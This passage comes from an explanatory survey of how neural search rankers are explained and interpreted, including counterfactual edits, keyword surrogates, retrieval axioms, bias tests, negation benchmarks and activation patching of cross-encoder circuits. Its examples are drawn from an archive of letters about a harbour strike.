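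RankSHAP needs relevance grades to calculate nDCG, and an archive rarely has any for its letters. The preprint also uses grades inferred from the ranker's own scores, but these give the original list an nDCG of 1 however bad it is. If a ranker put the letter about lightning first for "harbour strike", that order would count as perfect, and the words responsible for the mistake would get positive credit. This credit can still explain what the ranker did, but it would mislead a curator who took high credit to mean that a word is a good sign of relevance. Inferred grades may also give RankSHAP an advantage in tests of fidelity, since both the value and the test then measure agreement with the ranker.

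Newer work avoids some of these difficulties by using units larger than words. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) explains answers to questions made up of several conditions, called atoms. In an archive's database, such a question might be "Who worked at the port and wrote to the harbour master?" The system can process each atom either symbolically, by looking up recorded facts, or neurally, by also predicting facts that may be missing. The method credits each atom with a share of the resulting change in a particular answer's rank. If Thomas Keogh is 40th when the system only looks up facts and third when it predicts facts for both atoms, the credits divide a gain of 37 places between the two atoms. Because a question has only a few atoms, the credits can be calculated exactly. A gain in places is also easier to understand than a gain of 0.130 in nDCG. However, the explanation covers only whole atoms, so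 the historian would not learn from it why the neural part predicted that Keogh worked at the port.

### The smallest change that would alter the result

Someone who wants to know why a letter is in the top ten may prefer an answer without numbers, such as "It would drop out if these two sentences were missing." This is a counterfactual explanation, found by searching for the smallest edit that changes the outcome.

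*CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that produces such explanations for any ranker. The tool removes whole sentences to keep the remaining text grammatical. It tries removing each sentence alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, so no set smaller than the one it finds would have worked. The search can become slow because the ranker has to score the edited text each time, and a letter with 40 sentences has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

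To save time, CREDENCE starts with the sentences that contain the most query words. In its demonstration, a false article about microchips in vaccines ranked third for "covid outbreak". The article's first and last sentences each contained both query words, and removing these sentences moved the article to 11th place. Trying such sentences first slightly favours explanations that look like keyword matching, because the tool might stop before reaching another pair of sentences that mattered for its meaning. For letter C, which contains neither query word, the shortcut would not help.

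Counterfactuals can show relationships that attributions hide. Suppose letter C needs a probability of at least 0.5 to stay in the results. Removing only "dockers" leaves the probability at 0.70 and removing only "port" leaves it at 0.72, so the smallest edit that drops the letter removes both words. The explanation "it would drop out if both words were removed, but not if only one were" shows that either word is enough to keep the letter in the results, which the Shapley credits of 0.335 and 0.315 did not show. But it doesn't show how much the other words contributed.

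CREDENCE can also add words to the query instead of changing the document. Adding "5G" to "covid outbreak" raised the false article to second place, and adding "microchip" as well raised it to first. *Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023) similarly looks for a small edit to the query that would rank the lower of two documents above the other. If "lightning" had to be added to "harbour strike" before letter D overtook letter A, a historian would learn that the ranker had interpreted "strike" as a labour dispute. Historians can use such an explanation immediately, because they can change the query but not the letters.

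Artificial edits can produce texts that nobody would write, so CREDENCE also offers real documents as explanations. For the false article, it found a near copy outside the top ten that did not mention "covid" or "outbreak". An archive with several drafts of the same letter could use this to show readers which differences affected the ranking. The tool also lets users edit a document freely and rank it again. Replacing "covid" with "flu" and removing "outbreak" moved the article out of the top ten.

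Chandna and Sen address the opposite case, a document missing from the results, by looking for words that would bring it into the top k if added. Testing every combination with the real ranker would take too long, so they first train a simple classifier for each query to predict from word counts whether a document belongs in the top k. An optimisation procedure then looks for additions that change the classifier's prediction while keeping the document close to the original. When k is 10, the classifier may learn from only 20 documents, ten from the top ten and ten from outside it, so the suggested additions need to be checked against the real ranker.

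Chandna and Sen tested their method on 500 query-document pairs from each of three collections. With monoT5, a cross-encoder, their best version raised the document's rank in 82% of cases on short MS MARCO passages. The simpler method of adding frequent words from the top five results did so in 75%. On Robust04, both methods succeeded in 75% of cases. Any rise in rank counted as a success, even from 400th to 399th place, although the aim was to explain why the document was missing from the top ten.

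The suggestions were also long, usually between 10 and 18 words, which is a lot to add to a short catalogue description. A list of words also doesn't show where to put them, and their placement can affect a cross-encoder's ranking because the model takes word order into account. A curator who wants to make letter C easier to find could add only the listed words that truthfully describe the letter, then run the search again to see whether its rank has changed.

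## Do neural rankers follow rules that people can state?

A curator can't use an attribution for one letter to predict how the ranker will treat the next one. BM25 allows such predictions because its formula amounts to a few rules, such as "rare words count for more". If a neural ranker followed similar rules, even roughly, people could read the rules and ignore the parameters. To find out whether neural rankers do, researchers have looked for keyword queries that reproduce a neural ranking, compared neural rankings with rules written down in advance, and trained simple models to imitate neural ones.

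### A keyword query with the same results

Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, looked for extra query words that make a simple keyword ranker put documents in the same order as a more complex one. The keyword ranker is a surrogate for the complex one, and its longer query is the explanation. Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023), in *Explain like I am BM25*, call the result an "equivalent query" and also let it omit words the user typed.

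The dual encoder in the earlier example ranked the letters A, C, B, D for "harbour strike". BM25 gives A and D the same score and never finds C. Suppose that letters A and C each contain "dockers" once, that C also contains "port" once, and that the two words occur in 40 and 300 of the 10,000 letters. For the query "dockers port strike", BM25 then gives these scores:

| Letter | From "dockers" | From "port" | From "strike" | Score |
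|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.51 | 0 | 4.20 | 9.71 |
| C | 5.51 | 3.50 | 0 | 9.01 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4.20 | 4.20 |

This is the dual encoder's order. A historian could conclude that the ranker had treated "strike" as a stoppage by dock workers, and could also type the new query into any keyword search.

Other queries fit just as well. If "Thursday" occurred three times in A, twice in C, once in B and never in D, the query "Thursday" would produce the same order. Four letters make only six pairs, so a query can easily match their order by accident.

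Singh and Anand's results show how serious this problem is. Their method builds a table with a row for each candidate word and a column for each pair of documents. Each cell holds the word's score in the document that the complex ranker placed higher, minus its score in the other. The method then adds words one at a time, each time choosing the one that puts the most additional pairs in the right order. To check the chosen words, Singh and Anand applied the method to rankers that expand each query with ten known words, so the correct answer was known.

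When the method had to match only the 45 pairs among the top ten documents, it reproduced one ranker's order almost perfectly (Kendall's tau of 0.96), but only 13% of its words were correct. For "atypical squamous cells", the correct words included "tumor", "lesion" and "spindle", but the method gave "medicine", "clear" and "different". With 2,500 pairs, most of them from further down the list, 58% of the words were correct, although tau for the top ten fell to 0.50. Accuracy reached 87% when the method could also edit documents and see how the ranker's score changed, because it could then discard words that made no difference. A close match with the order is weak evidence that the words are right. An archive that can see its ranker's scores can get a much better explanation than one that sees only the list.

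Nobody knows which words a correct explanation of DRMM, the early matching network, would contain, so Singh and Anand could only give examples. DRMM was trained on news articles, and its explanation for the query "afghanistan flag" included "US" and "official". The explanation for another neural ranker, whose word vectors came from Wikipedia, included "flagpole" and "hoist". Singh and Anand attribute the difference to news coverage of the war in Afghanistan. That is plausible, but DRMM's explanation also included "dave" and "november", which look like accidents.

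Llordes and colleagues tested newer rankers on web questions. Their program looks for an equivalent query, one that makes BM25 return results similar to the neural ranker's. It starts from an empty query and repeatedly adds or removes words, taking new ones from the neural ranker's top ten documents. It keeps several promising queries so that it can go back when one stops improving. BM25 shared about three of its top ten documents with the neural rankers when given the user's original query, and nearly seven when given the equivalent query. Rank-biased overlap, which also depends on the order of the results, rose from about 0.1 to 0.5. Finding an equivalent query took around six seconds, which is slow for a results page but acceptable for a curator's investigation.

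In one example, the question was about the most popular food in Switzerland. The equivalent query for monoT5, a cross-encoder, contained "dish" and "vacherin", and the one for another neural ranker contained "meat" and a stem of "appenzeller". Vacherin and Appenzeller are both Swiss cheeses, so the two rankers seem to have reached similar documents through different words.

Llordes and colleagues didn't check whether the rankers relied on these words. The words come from the same ten documents that the query has to find, so the program could probably recover several of them even if someone had chosen those documents for another reason. The two rankings can also put the same documents in a different order. For a question about durable medical equipment, BM25 used the equivalent query and returned the same ten documents as monoT5, but the rank-biased overlap was only 0.21, and the query didn't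 explain which document came first.

### Rules for a good ranking

A retrieval axiom is a rule that a good ranking should obey. Researchers wrote most of these rules for keyword formulas, and they can use algebra to prove whether a formula obeys them. BM25, for example, obeys the rule that each additional occurrence of a query word should add less to the score than the one before. Nobody can do this algebra for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers test neural rankers on diagnostic datasets, collections of document pairs that differ in the way a rule describes.

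In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, Câmara and Hauff (2022) made such datasets for nine axioms. They took web questions and the top 100 documents for each, and searched for pairs of documents that met a rule's conditions. For the first rule, the two documents had to be almost equally long, and one had to contain every query word at least as often as the other did, and at least one query word more often. This gave 119,690 test cases without anyone having to judge relevance. For the rule about repeated documents, Câmara and Hauff pasted copies of a document one after another.

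They tested query likelihood, an older keyword method, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they had trained as a cross-encoder. The table shows how often each ranker followed the rule. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Rule | Query likelihood | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| More occurrences of a query word raise the score | 99% | 61% |
| Each further occurrence adds less | 70% | 39% |
| Rarer query words count for more | 88% | 51% |
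| Adding words from outside the query lowers the score | 50% | 50% |
| Repeating the whole document does not lower the score | 100% | 0% |
| Query words that are closer together raise the score | 39% | 41% |
| Words similar in meaning to the query raise the score | 49% | 50% |
| An exact match counts at least as much as similar words | 70% | 51% |
| Words related to different parts of the query raise the score | 70% | 51% |

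DistilBERT hardly followed the rules, yet it ranked documents much better than query likelihood, with an nDCG of 0.363 against 0.263. Câmara and Hauff conclude that the existing axioms are unsuitable for analysing BERT.

Some of the rules are poor guides to relevance. Câmara and Hauff checked which document each rule favoured in test pairs that included a document human judges had marked as relevant. The rule about more occurrences favoured the relevant document in 91% of these pairs, but the first rule about similar meaning did so in only 44% and the rule about closeness in only 18%. A good ranker ought to break rules like the last two fairly often. The rule about repeated documents is also questionable. If someone pasted letter A twice into one file, BM25 would raise the score from 9.25 to 9.75, although the historian would learn nothing new from the file. DistilBERT does not raise the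 score for such repetition, which may be better.

The tests were imperfect too. Query likelihood normally penalises longer documents, but it reached only 50% on the rule about additional words, which suggests that those pairs also differed in other ways. Câmara and Hauff measured similarity of meaning with word vectors that ignore context, so DistilBERT's rankings may have reflected similarity more accurately than the test did.

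Later work suggests that neural rankers do not ignore the rules altogether. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) used diagnostic pairs to locate components inside a neural ranker that encode the rule that more occurrences of a query term should raise a document's score. A ranker can encode a rule and still break it in many real pairs, because other parts of the calculation outweigh it. Axioms can also be useful in training. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) cites an experiment by Rosset and colleagues in which penalizing neural rankers for breaking axioms helped them learn faster and cope better with new data.

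### Combining the rules

A single rule may explain little because real rankings depend on several rules that can conflict. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines 20 rules, called axioms, including variants. For each pair of documents, every axiom gives 1 if it favours the first, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it doesn't apply. For example, the dual encoder ranked letter C above letter B. The rule about more occurrences favours B, which contains "strike" twice, while the rule about similar meaning favours C. A rule that rewards documents containing every query word gives 0, since neither letter contains both words.

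A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then learns to predict the ranker's choices from these values. Völske and colleagues trained one forest for each query and tested it on pairs left out of its training. The table shows how often it predicted the ranker's order correctly. Guessing would again be correct 50% of the time.

| Ranker | News articles (Robust04) | Web pages (MS MARCO) |
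|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75% | 64% |
| TF-IDF, another keyword formula | 66% | 60% |
| DRMM | 68% | not tested |
| PACRR-DRMM | 72% | not tested |
| Two rankers built on BERT | not tested | 59% and 61% |

BERT's figures are low, but the axioms predict only 64% of BM25's choices on web pages, even though we know BM25's formula exactly. The forest learns which document each rule favours but not by how much, and BM25's order depends on the amounts. A low figure therefore reflects a limit of the method and doesn't show that BERT follows principles nobody has thought of. The forest predicted the order of two documents much better when their scores were far apart.

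The forest's ranking of rules by importance can also mislead. PL2, another keyword formula, uses only exact matches, yet for pairs with large differences in PL2's scores, two versions of the rule about similar meaning were among the forest's three most important rules. Documents that repeat a query word probably tend to contain related words too, so the forest can use either to make its predictions.

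In one news search for "piracy", the judges wanted articles about piracy at sea, but many of DRMM's top ten were about computer piracy. The forest relied most on a rule that, for a one-word query, favours articles that use the word more often. This might help a curator, since it suggests that DRMM was counting the word instead of distinguishing its meanings. But Völske and colleagues report that the axioms agreed poorly with the order of the top ten, and that the forest did well on this query because of pairs of articles lower in the ranking, which few searchers would look at.

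### Imitating ColBERT with familiar features

An imitation can use measurements, including a document's actual BM25 score, instead of yes-or-no preferences. In *NEAT-IR*, Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues (2026) calculated 26 such features, including the share of query words that a passage contains, the position of the first match and the passage's length. They used these features to imitate ColBERT, a neural ranker that stores a vector for every token, on 48,250 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO.

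One model predicted ColBERT's scores and explained only about 28% of their variance, but another predicted the order of the passages and reached an nDCG of 0.99. Sukherman and colleagues call this difference the "score–rank gap" and suggest that ColBERT's order on this dataset can largely be recovered from classical features.

There is no contradiction in principle, because a model can get every order right and most scores wrong. Suppose ColBERT and an imitation give these scores to three passages for each of two queries:

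| | ColBERT | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 25, 22, 18 | 20, 17, 13 |
| Second query | 15, 12, 8 | 20, 17, 13 |

The imitation puts both lists in the same order as ColBERT. Each of its scores is off by 5 points, and the squared errors add up to 150. The squared differences between ColBERT's scores and their overall average add up to 199.3, so the explained share is 1 − 150 / 199.3, or about 25%. The imitation misses only that ColBERT's scores are 10 points higher for the first query than for the second, which doesn't affect the order readers see in either list.

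The claim of near-perfect order is less well supported. Each query had only five passages, or ten pairs to order. The average Kendall's tau between the imitation and ColBERT was 0.38, which means they agreed on about seven of the ten pairs, compared with the five expected from guessing.

The nDCG of 0.99 is hard to interpret because Sukherman and colleagues don't state how they turned ColBERT's scores into relevance grades. If they used the scores directly, almost any order would get a high nDCG. With scores of 25, 23, 22, 21 and 19, a random order averages 0.97, and the exact reverse gets 0.94. Their figure for a random order, 0.59, assumes that one passage is relevant and the other four are irrelevant. Under that assumption, 0.99 would mean that the imitation put the right passage first for about 98% of queries, which would be very surprising for a model that mostly counts words. Kendall's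 tau can't show which grades they used, since a list with the right passage first and the rest in random order has an average tau of 0.4.

The 28% and the tau of 0.38 are safer figures, and by either measure much of ColBERT's behaviour remains unexplained. Sukherman and colleagues also warn that many MS MARCO queries are short factual questions for which matching words works well. They expect an imitation to do worse where relevant passages are worded differently from the query, as letter C is, and propose a test with 100 candidates per query.

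### Do language models rank like BM25?

Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, compared language models directly with BM25. To keep first-stage retrieval from influencing the results, they gave every ranker the same 345 groups of eight news articles. An editor had grouped each set of eight as sources on one story, and the query was the first sentence of the editor's summary. Arat and Sefer cut every article to 600 characters and showed the articles to all the models in the same shuffled order.

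| Model | Kendall's tau with BM25 | Pairs in the same order, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | about 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | about 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | about 20 |

Arat and Sefer conclude that the models do not simply reproduce a keyword ranking. *NEAT-IR* reports a tau of 0.38, close to GPT-5-mini's result, but draws the opposite conclusion. Among other differences between the experiments, *NEAT-IR* used 26 features and a model trained for the purpose, while Arat and Sefer used plain BM25. Measured by tau, neither study shows that keyword features can stand in for a neural ranker.

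The language models' choices were not easy to describe by another rule either. Their top three articles contained 5 to 9 percentage points less of the query's vocabulary than BM25's. Arat and Sefer also tested whether the models avoid repetition, as a diversifying ranker does by passing over articles similar to those already chosen. When each ranker selected five articles, Llama's overlapped with one another less than BM25's did, while GPT-5-mini's overlapped more. A curator who replaced one model with another might therefore change how varied the first page is, even though both had the same instruction to rank by relevance.

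Arat and Sefer found similar disagreement on 123 web queries with 100 passages each. On average, 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's top three passages were relevant, as were 69% of a small cross-encoder's, but the two models shared only about one of the three. When a query has many relevant documents, two good rankers can show people mostly different ones. The main experiment covers three fairly small models and one prompt, so it doesn't show how the strongest current models would rank the same articles.

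### Preferences nobody intended

Researchers can test a ranker without a known rule by changing one property of a document and checking whether the score moves when it shouldn't. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, did this with facts from Wikipedia articles. They turned each fact into a question, such as where a person was born, and made two versions of a document, both containing the answer. Each test used 250 questions.

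| Test | Version that dual encoders preferred | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence followed by other text |
| Position | The sentence with the answer comes first | The same sentence comes last |
| Exact match | The name as written in the question | Another form of the name |
| Repetition | Further sentences repeat the name | Further sentences do not mention it |

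Length, exact match and repetition correspond to rules in the earlier table of axioms. BM25 has all three preferences by design, so whether they count as principles or biases depends partly on whether they help. Fayyaz and colleagues did not test DistilBERT, but their results suggest another possible explanation for its poor showing. Their pairs differed in one controlled respect, whereas real web pages differ in hundreds, so a consistent preference can still be too weak to decide most real comparisons.

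Câmara and Hauff don't list the preference for early text, and BM25 doesn't have it. It could matter a great deal in an archive, where a docker's letter might begin with a page of family news before it describes the strike, while the harbour master's report mentions the dispute in its first line. The preference for exact forms is just as relevant. One dual encoder in the study failed to match "esteban gomez" with "estevao gomes", so a historian looking for Thomas Keogh can't assume that it will find him under another spelling. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that longer documents are at a disadvantage because unrelated text dilutes the answer in the document's single vector.

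The preferences are most harmful together. Fayyaz and colleagues compared a short document that repeated the name from the question but did not contain the answer with a document that contained the answer surrounded by eight unrelated sentences. Six dual encoders preferred the document with the answer in at most 2.4% of cases, ColBERT in 7.6% and the much larger ReasonIR-8B in 8.0%. The archival equivalent would be a catalogue entry reading "Harbour strike. Harbour strike file, see strike correspondence" ranking above a long first-hand account of the strike.

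This test was deliberately unfair, and real documents rarely consist of one useful sentence among eight from somewhere else. But the ranking can still affect people who never see it. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document with the answer. The dual encoders always preferred a short document that also stated a false answer, and GPT-4o did worse with that document than with none at all.

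Neural rankers can also favour text written by language models over human text with a similar meaning. Earlier researchers suggested, among other explanations, that rankers and language models have similar designs, or that rankers prefer predictable wording. Two papers from 2026 point to training instead. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) compared models before and after training on examples of relevant documents. Before this training, a model called E5 favoured machine-written text by 117% on one collection and human text by 51% on another, measured by the relative difference in nDCG for the top result. Afterwards, it favoured machine-written text on both, by 23% on the first and 29% on the second.

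*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that rankers learn this preference from training examples in which superficial features of a text happen to correlate with relevance. The ranker learns to treat these features as signs of relevance, and machine-written text tends to have them. If this is right and an archive uses AI to describe part of its holdings, those descriptions could rank above archivists' older ones for reasons unrelated to the records. Neither paper tested catalogue descriptions.

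### Negation

"The dockers accepted the offer" and "The dockers did not accept the offer" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. The NevIR test measures whether rankers detect such differences. Each item has two passages that differ only in a negation, and two queries, one matching each passage. A ranker gets credit only if it ranks the correct passage first for both queries, so random choices score 25%. A ranker that ignores the negation will usually rank the same passage first both times and get one of the two queries wrong, so it can score below 25%.

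Most rankers in the original NevIR study scored at or below 25%. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. Language models that rank a whole list at once did best, scoring about 20% better than earlier approaches but still below people. Training on NevIR's own examples raised scores, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to queries that exclude something, such as one asking which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. Only a cross-encoder learned to handle both the NevIR test and these exclusion queries.

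*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested negation in a setting closer to real search, where the two passages were ranked among many others. A first stage that merged keyword and neural scores got both queries right for 10.8% of pairs. A cross-encoder that reranked its top 20 results raised this to 43.4%, and the language model Qwen3-14B raised it to 59.0%. Qwen graded each passage from 0 to 4, and for 27% of queries it gave both passages the same grade. The system broke these ties using the first stage's order, and most of its remaining mistakes came from them.

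Handling negation better doesn't always improve a ranking. Bian and colleagues trained another ranker only on pairs from the test. It chose the right passage of the two for 56.6% of queries, compared with 52.3% for the first stage. But it ranked the right passage 92nd on average, while the first stage ranked it fourth. The training compared the two passages only with each other, so it didn't teach the ranker where they belonged among the rest.

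The test's official answers are also less certain than its design suggests. When Bian and colleagues had people review 76 queries, the reviewers judged the two passages equally good for 19, could not decide on four, and disagreed with the official answer on five others. So some of the rankers' apparent failures may be cases where a careful reader would not have chosen the official answer either.

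## What happens inside a neural ranker?

Most of the methods described so far change a text or a query and watch what happens to the ranking. They can't show how the ranker computes a score from the words. Anyone with a copy of the model can also read and change the values it computes along the way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this to try to work out which parts of a network perform which steps.

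### Layers, heads and probes

Each layer of BERT or a large language model has attention heads, which mix information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, so later layers can still use what earlier ones contributed. A token "attends to" another when a head gives the second token a large weight. Researchers number layers and heads from zero and write the layer first, so head 4.9 is head 9 in layer 4.

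Probing is the older way to study these vectors. A researcher collects them from one layer for many query-document pairs, then trains a small classifier to predict a known property, such as how often a query word occurs in the document. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain that information. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) summarises one such study, which found that the feed-forward layers of language-model rerankers prominently encode word counts and the share of query words a document contains.

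But a probe can only find a correlation. It might detect from a letter's vectors that the letter mentions a Thursday, because BERT learned about weekdays before anyone trained it to rank. The ranker may not use this information. To find out, someone has to alter that information inside the network and see whether the score changes.

### Swapping values between two runs

Activation patching makes such a change using two nearly identical texts. Suppose the query is "where is Quebec". The baseline text is "Quebec is a small city in Canada", followed by the filler word "a", and the changed text ends with a second "Quebec" instead. The filler keeps the two texts equally long, so every value in one run has a counterpart in the other. The method takes three runs, shown here with invented scores:

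1. The ranker processes the baseline text and gives it a score of 2.0.
2. The ranker processes the changed text and gives it 3.0. The software stores the output of every head.
3. The ranker processes the baseline text again, but the software replaces the output of head 4.9 with the stored output from the second run. The score is now 2.4.

Head 4.9 has recovered (2.4 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.4 of the difference. On this scale, 0 means the head has no effect and 1 means it accounts for the whole difference. Researchers repeat the third run for every head.

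This doesn't show how head 4.9 affects the score. It might do so directly or by passing information to a later head. Path patching can test a single connection, such as the one from head 4.9 to head 10.1, in four runs:

1. The ranker processes the baseline text, and the software stores all the values.
2. It does the same for the changed text.
3. The ranker processes the baseline text with head 4.9's output from the second run. The software holds everything else at its baseline value and recalculates only head 10.1.
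4. The ranker processes the baseline text with this new value for head 10.1, and the software records the score.

If the score is 2.3, then this connection carries 0.3 of the difference. Researchers start with the heads that affect the score directly, then look for the heads that feed those, and so on back to the input. They call the resulting diagram of connected parts a circuit.

In *MechIR*, Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced free software for activation patching in both dual encoders and cross-encoders. They tried it on a sample of 1,000 from two web search test sets, adding either a random query word or the rarest one. In the cross-encoder, several heads, mostly in the last layers, responded consistently. In the dual encoder, many heads had a small effect and none stood out. This makes sense because no head in a dual encoder can compare the query with the document.

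### Heads that count words

The first study to use activation patching on a ranker nevertheless examined a dual encoder. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024), Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff studied TAS-B, a small model with six layers and 72 attention heads. They added query words to documents, as in the Quebec example, and traced the information about the added words to four of the heads.

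*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* largely confirmed this, but found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. After the correction, heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 remained. The first two mainly connect the added word with its other occurrences in the document. All three had a clear effect in documents that already ranked near the top and hardly any in those near the bottom, so they seem to strengthen good matches more than detect them. Their effect turned negative when the extra word came at the start of the document instead of the end, whereas a simple word counter would give the same result in both places.

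Both studies used the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, for which the added word changed the scores most. This selection makes a counting mechanism easier to find, and may be why individual heads stood out here but not in the dual encoder that Parry and colleagues tested. It also means the heads may matter less for ordinary queries.

The reproduction also tested saturation, the rule that each extra occurrence of a word should add less to the score. It added a query word up to 11 times and compared each version with the one before. An extra occurrence lowered the score in about 8% of cases at first, but this later rose to 39%. The analysis excluded those cases and found that, in the rest, the effects of four heads grew increasingly slowly over the first five steps, roughly along a logarithmic curve. This fits the rule, but a curve with two adjustable values can fit almost any short series that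 rises and flattens, and text that repeats one word 11 times is unlike anything in the training data. Curators may find the 39% more useful, because it suggests that padding a catalogue entry with a search term can push it down the list.

### BM25 inside a cross-encoder?

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, made a much larger claim. They concluded that a cross-encoder computes a version of BM25 that counts similar words as well as identical ones. They studied a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and used path patching on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of queries and documents. In some tests, the changed text repeated a query word. In others, it added a similar word, which for "Quebec" was "Toronto". Path patching led to three groups of heads:

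| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Matching heads | 13 heads in layers 0 to 8 | Connect query words with identical and similar words in the document |
| Query contextualisation heads | 8.10 and 9.11 | Spread information about the rarest query words across the query |
| Relevance scoring heads | 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 | Gather the information about each query word for the final score |

In the matching heads, a query word attends more strongly to document words with a similar meaning. The average correlation between attention and similarity is 0.50, compared with 0.13 in the other heads. A query word's soft term frequency is the sum of its attention weights across the document, a count that gives partial credit for similar words. When Lu and colleagues replaced the output of all 13 heads with its average value, the mean score of documents with a repeated query word fell from 5.1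 to −4.4. However, they don't report the effect of doing the same to 13 other heads.

In the two query contextualisation heads, all the query words attend mainly to the one or two rarest. A word's contribution can therefore depend on the rest of the query, which makes the score harder to divide among the query words. BM25 has no equivalent to these heads and scores each query word separately.

The relevance scoring heads pass information from the query words to the marker at the start of the input, whose final vector produces the score. Head 10.1 attends mainly to the rarest query words, head 10.10 to the most common ones, and heads 10.4 and 10.7 to those in between. The first version of Lu, Chen and Eickhoff's *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025) gives correlations with word rarity of 0.88 for head 10.1, about 0.8 for heads 10.4 and 10.7, and 0.21 for head 10.10.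 The same four heads mattered most for both exact matches and similar words, although exact matches changed the score more.

If this account is right, it would explain how a cross-encoder can find letter C. Suppose the letter has a soft term frequency of 0.8 for "harbour", mostly because it contains "port", and 0.7 for "strike", because it contains "downed tools". Multiplying these invented counts by the IDF values from the historian's collection gives 0.8 × 3.22 + 0.7 × 4.20 = 5.52, where BM25 gives zero. A curator could read this sum almost as easily as the original BM25 table. The same mechanism could also cause mistakes. A ranker that treats "Toronto" as partial evidence for "Quebec" may also treat one port's name as partial evidence for another when a historian needs to distinguish them.

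### Changing a word's importance

The model also needs a measure of how rare each word is. Lu and colleagues looked for one in the embedding matrix, a table that holds the starting vector for each of the model's 30,522 tokens. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of simpler ones, each made by multiplying a fixed direction by one number per token. In the strongest of these, the tokens' numbers have a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO, so a lower number usually means a rarer token. These numbers account for about half of the variation in IDF (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

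To test whether the ranker uses the numbers, Lu and colleagues edited them. They used the query "computer science department number" and two documents, one containing only the word "computer" repeated and the other only "science" repeated. Changing the number for "computer" to make the word seem rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's. Making the word seem more common had the opposite effect. Head 10.1 also attended more to the edited word when it seemed rarer. The trend reversed slightly for some sizes of edit, but this is still much better evidence than the correlation alone. The main weakness is that real documents don't consist of one repeated word.

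Such edits could have practical uses. Lu and colleagues collected 17,537 cases in which inserting an offensive word significantly raised a document's score. After they reduced the word's importance, the document with the word ranked below the clean version in 80% of cases. Even a very large reduction lowered nDCG by only 1.4%. An archive would have to use such an edit carefully, because it would also push down historical letters that contain offensive language, including those a historian of prejudice is looking for.

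### How much does the circuit explain?

To test the whole account, Lu and colleagues combined its parts into a formula. For each query word, the formula uses the word's rarity number, its soft term frequency in the 13 matching heads, and the product of the two, which corresponds to IDF × tf in BM25. They used regression to find the weights that best reproduce the cross-encoder's scores, with separate weights for each query length. They fitted the weights on 80% of the examples from 12 test collections and tested the formula on the remaining 20%. The documents were BM25's top ten for each query.

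| Method | Correlation with the cross-encoder's scores (median) | Average nDCG | Share of the cross-encoder's nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 1 | 0.510 | 100% |
| Formula built from the circuit | 0.84 | 0.451 | 88% |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.527 | 103% |
| Formula with random inputs | 0.00 | 0.350 | 69% |

The high correlation of 0.84 means that the formula accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores, compared with 21% for BM25. But the comparison favors the formula, because its inputs include the cross-encoder's own attention weights, which can't be calculated without running most of the cross-encoder. The formula's weights were also fitted to the cross-encoder's scores, using the same 12 collections that supplied the test examples.

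The 88% figure is much weaker evidence, because with only ten candidates even a random order gets a fairly high nDCG, and random inputs reached 69%. The cross-encoder scored 0.160 higher than random inputs, and the formula recovered 0.101 of that gap, or 63%.

BM25, which only matches words, scored slightly higher than the cross-encoder on these documents. The test also leaves out the cases where a neural ranker is most useful, because BM25 chose the candidates and would never have chosen letter C. The circuit may well describe how the model handles "port" in a search for "harbour", but this experiment can't confirm that for documents that share no words with the query.

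It is also unclear how closely the calculation resembles BM25. Lu and colleagues don't report how well the formula does without the product of rarity and soft term frequency, the part most characteristic of BM25. Their evidence for a length correction is contradictory. In the main text, attention to matching words falls as irrelevant sentences are added, but in an appendix it rises even though the score falls. They also didn't analyse what the feed-forward networks contribute, although these hold about two thirds of the parameters in each layer. They acknowledge this gap, and add that the model may use general knowledge or follow another keyword formula.

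Lu and colleagues suggest that their circuit explains why BERT did so badly in the tests by Câmara and Hauff. Those tests checked one rule at a time, whereas the cross-encoder combines several. This explanation is plausible. Völske and colleagues combined 20 rules and still predicted only about 60% of BERT's choices on web pages, but their method ignored the strength of each preference, so the two results are compatible. However, Lu and colleagues found the circuit in a single small model, and other rankers may work differently.

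### Inside language-model rerankers

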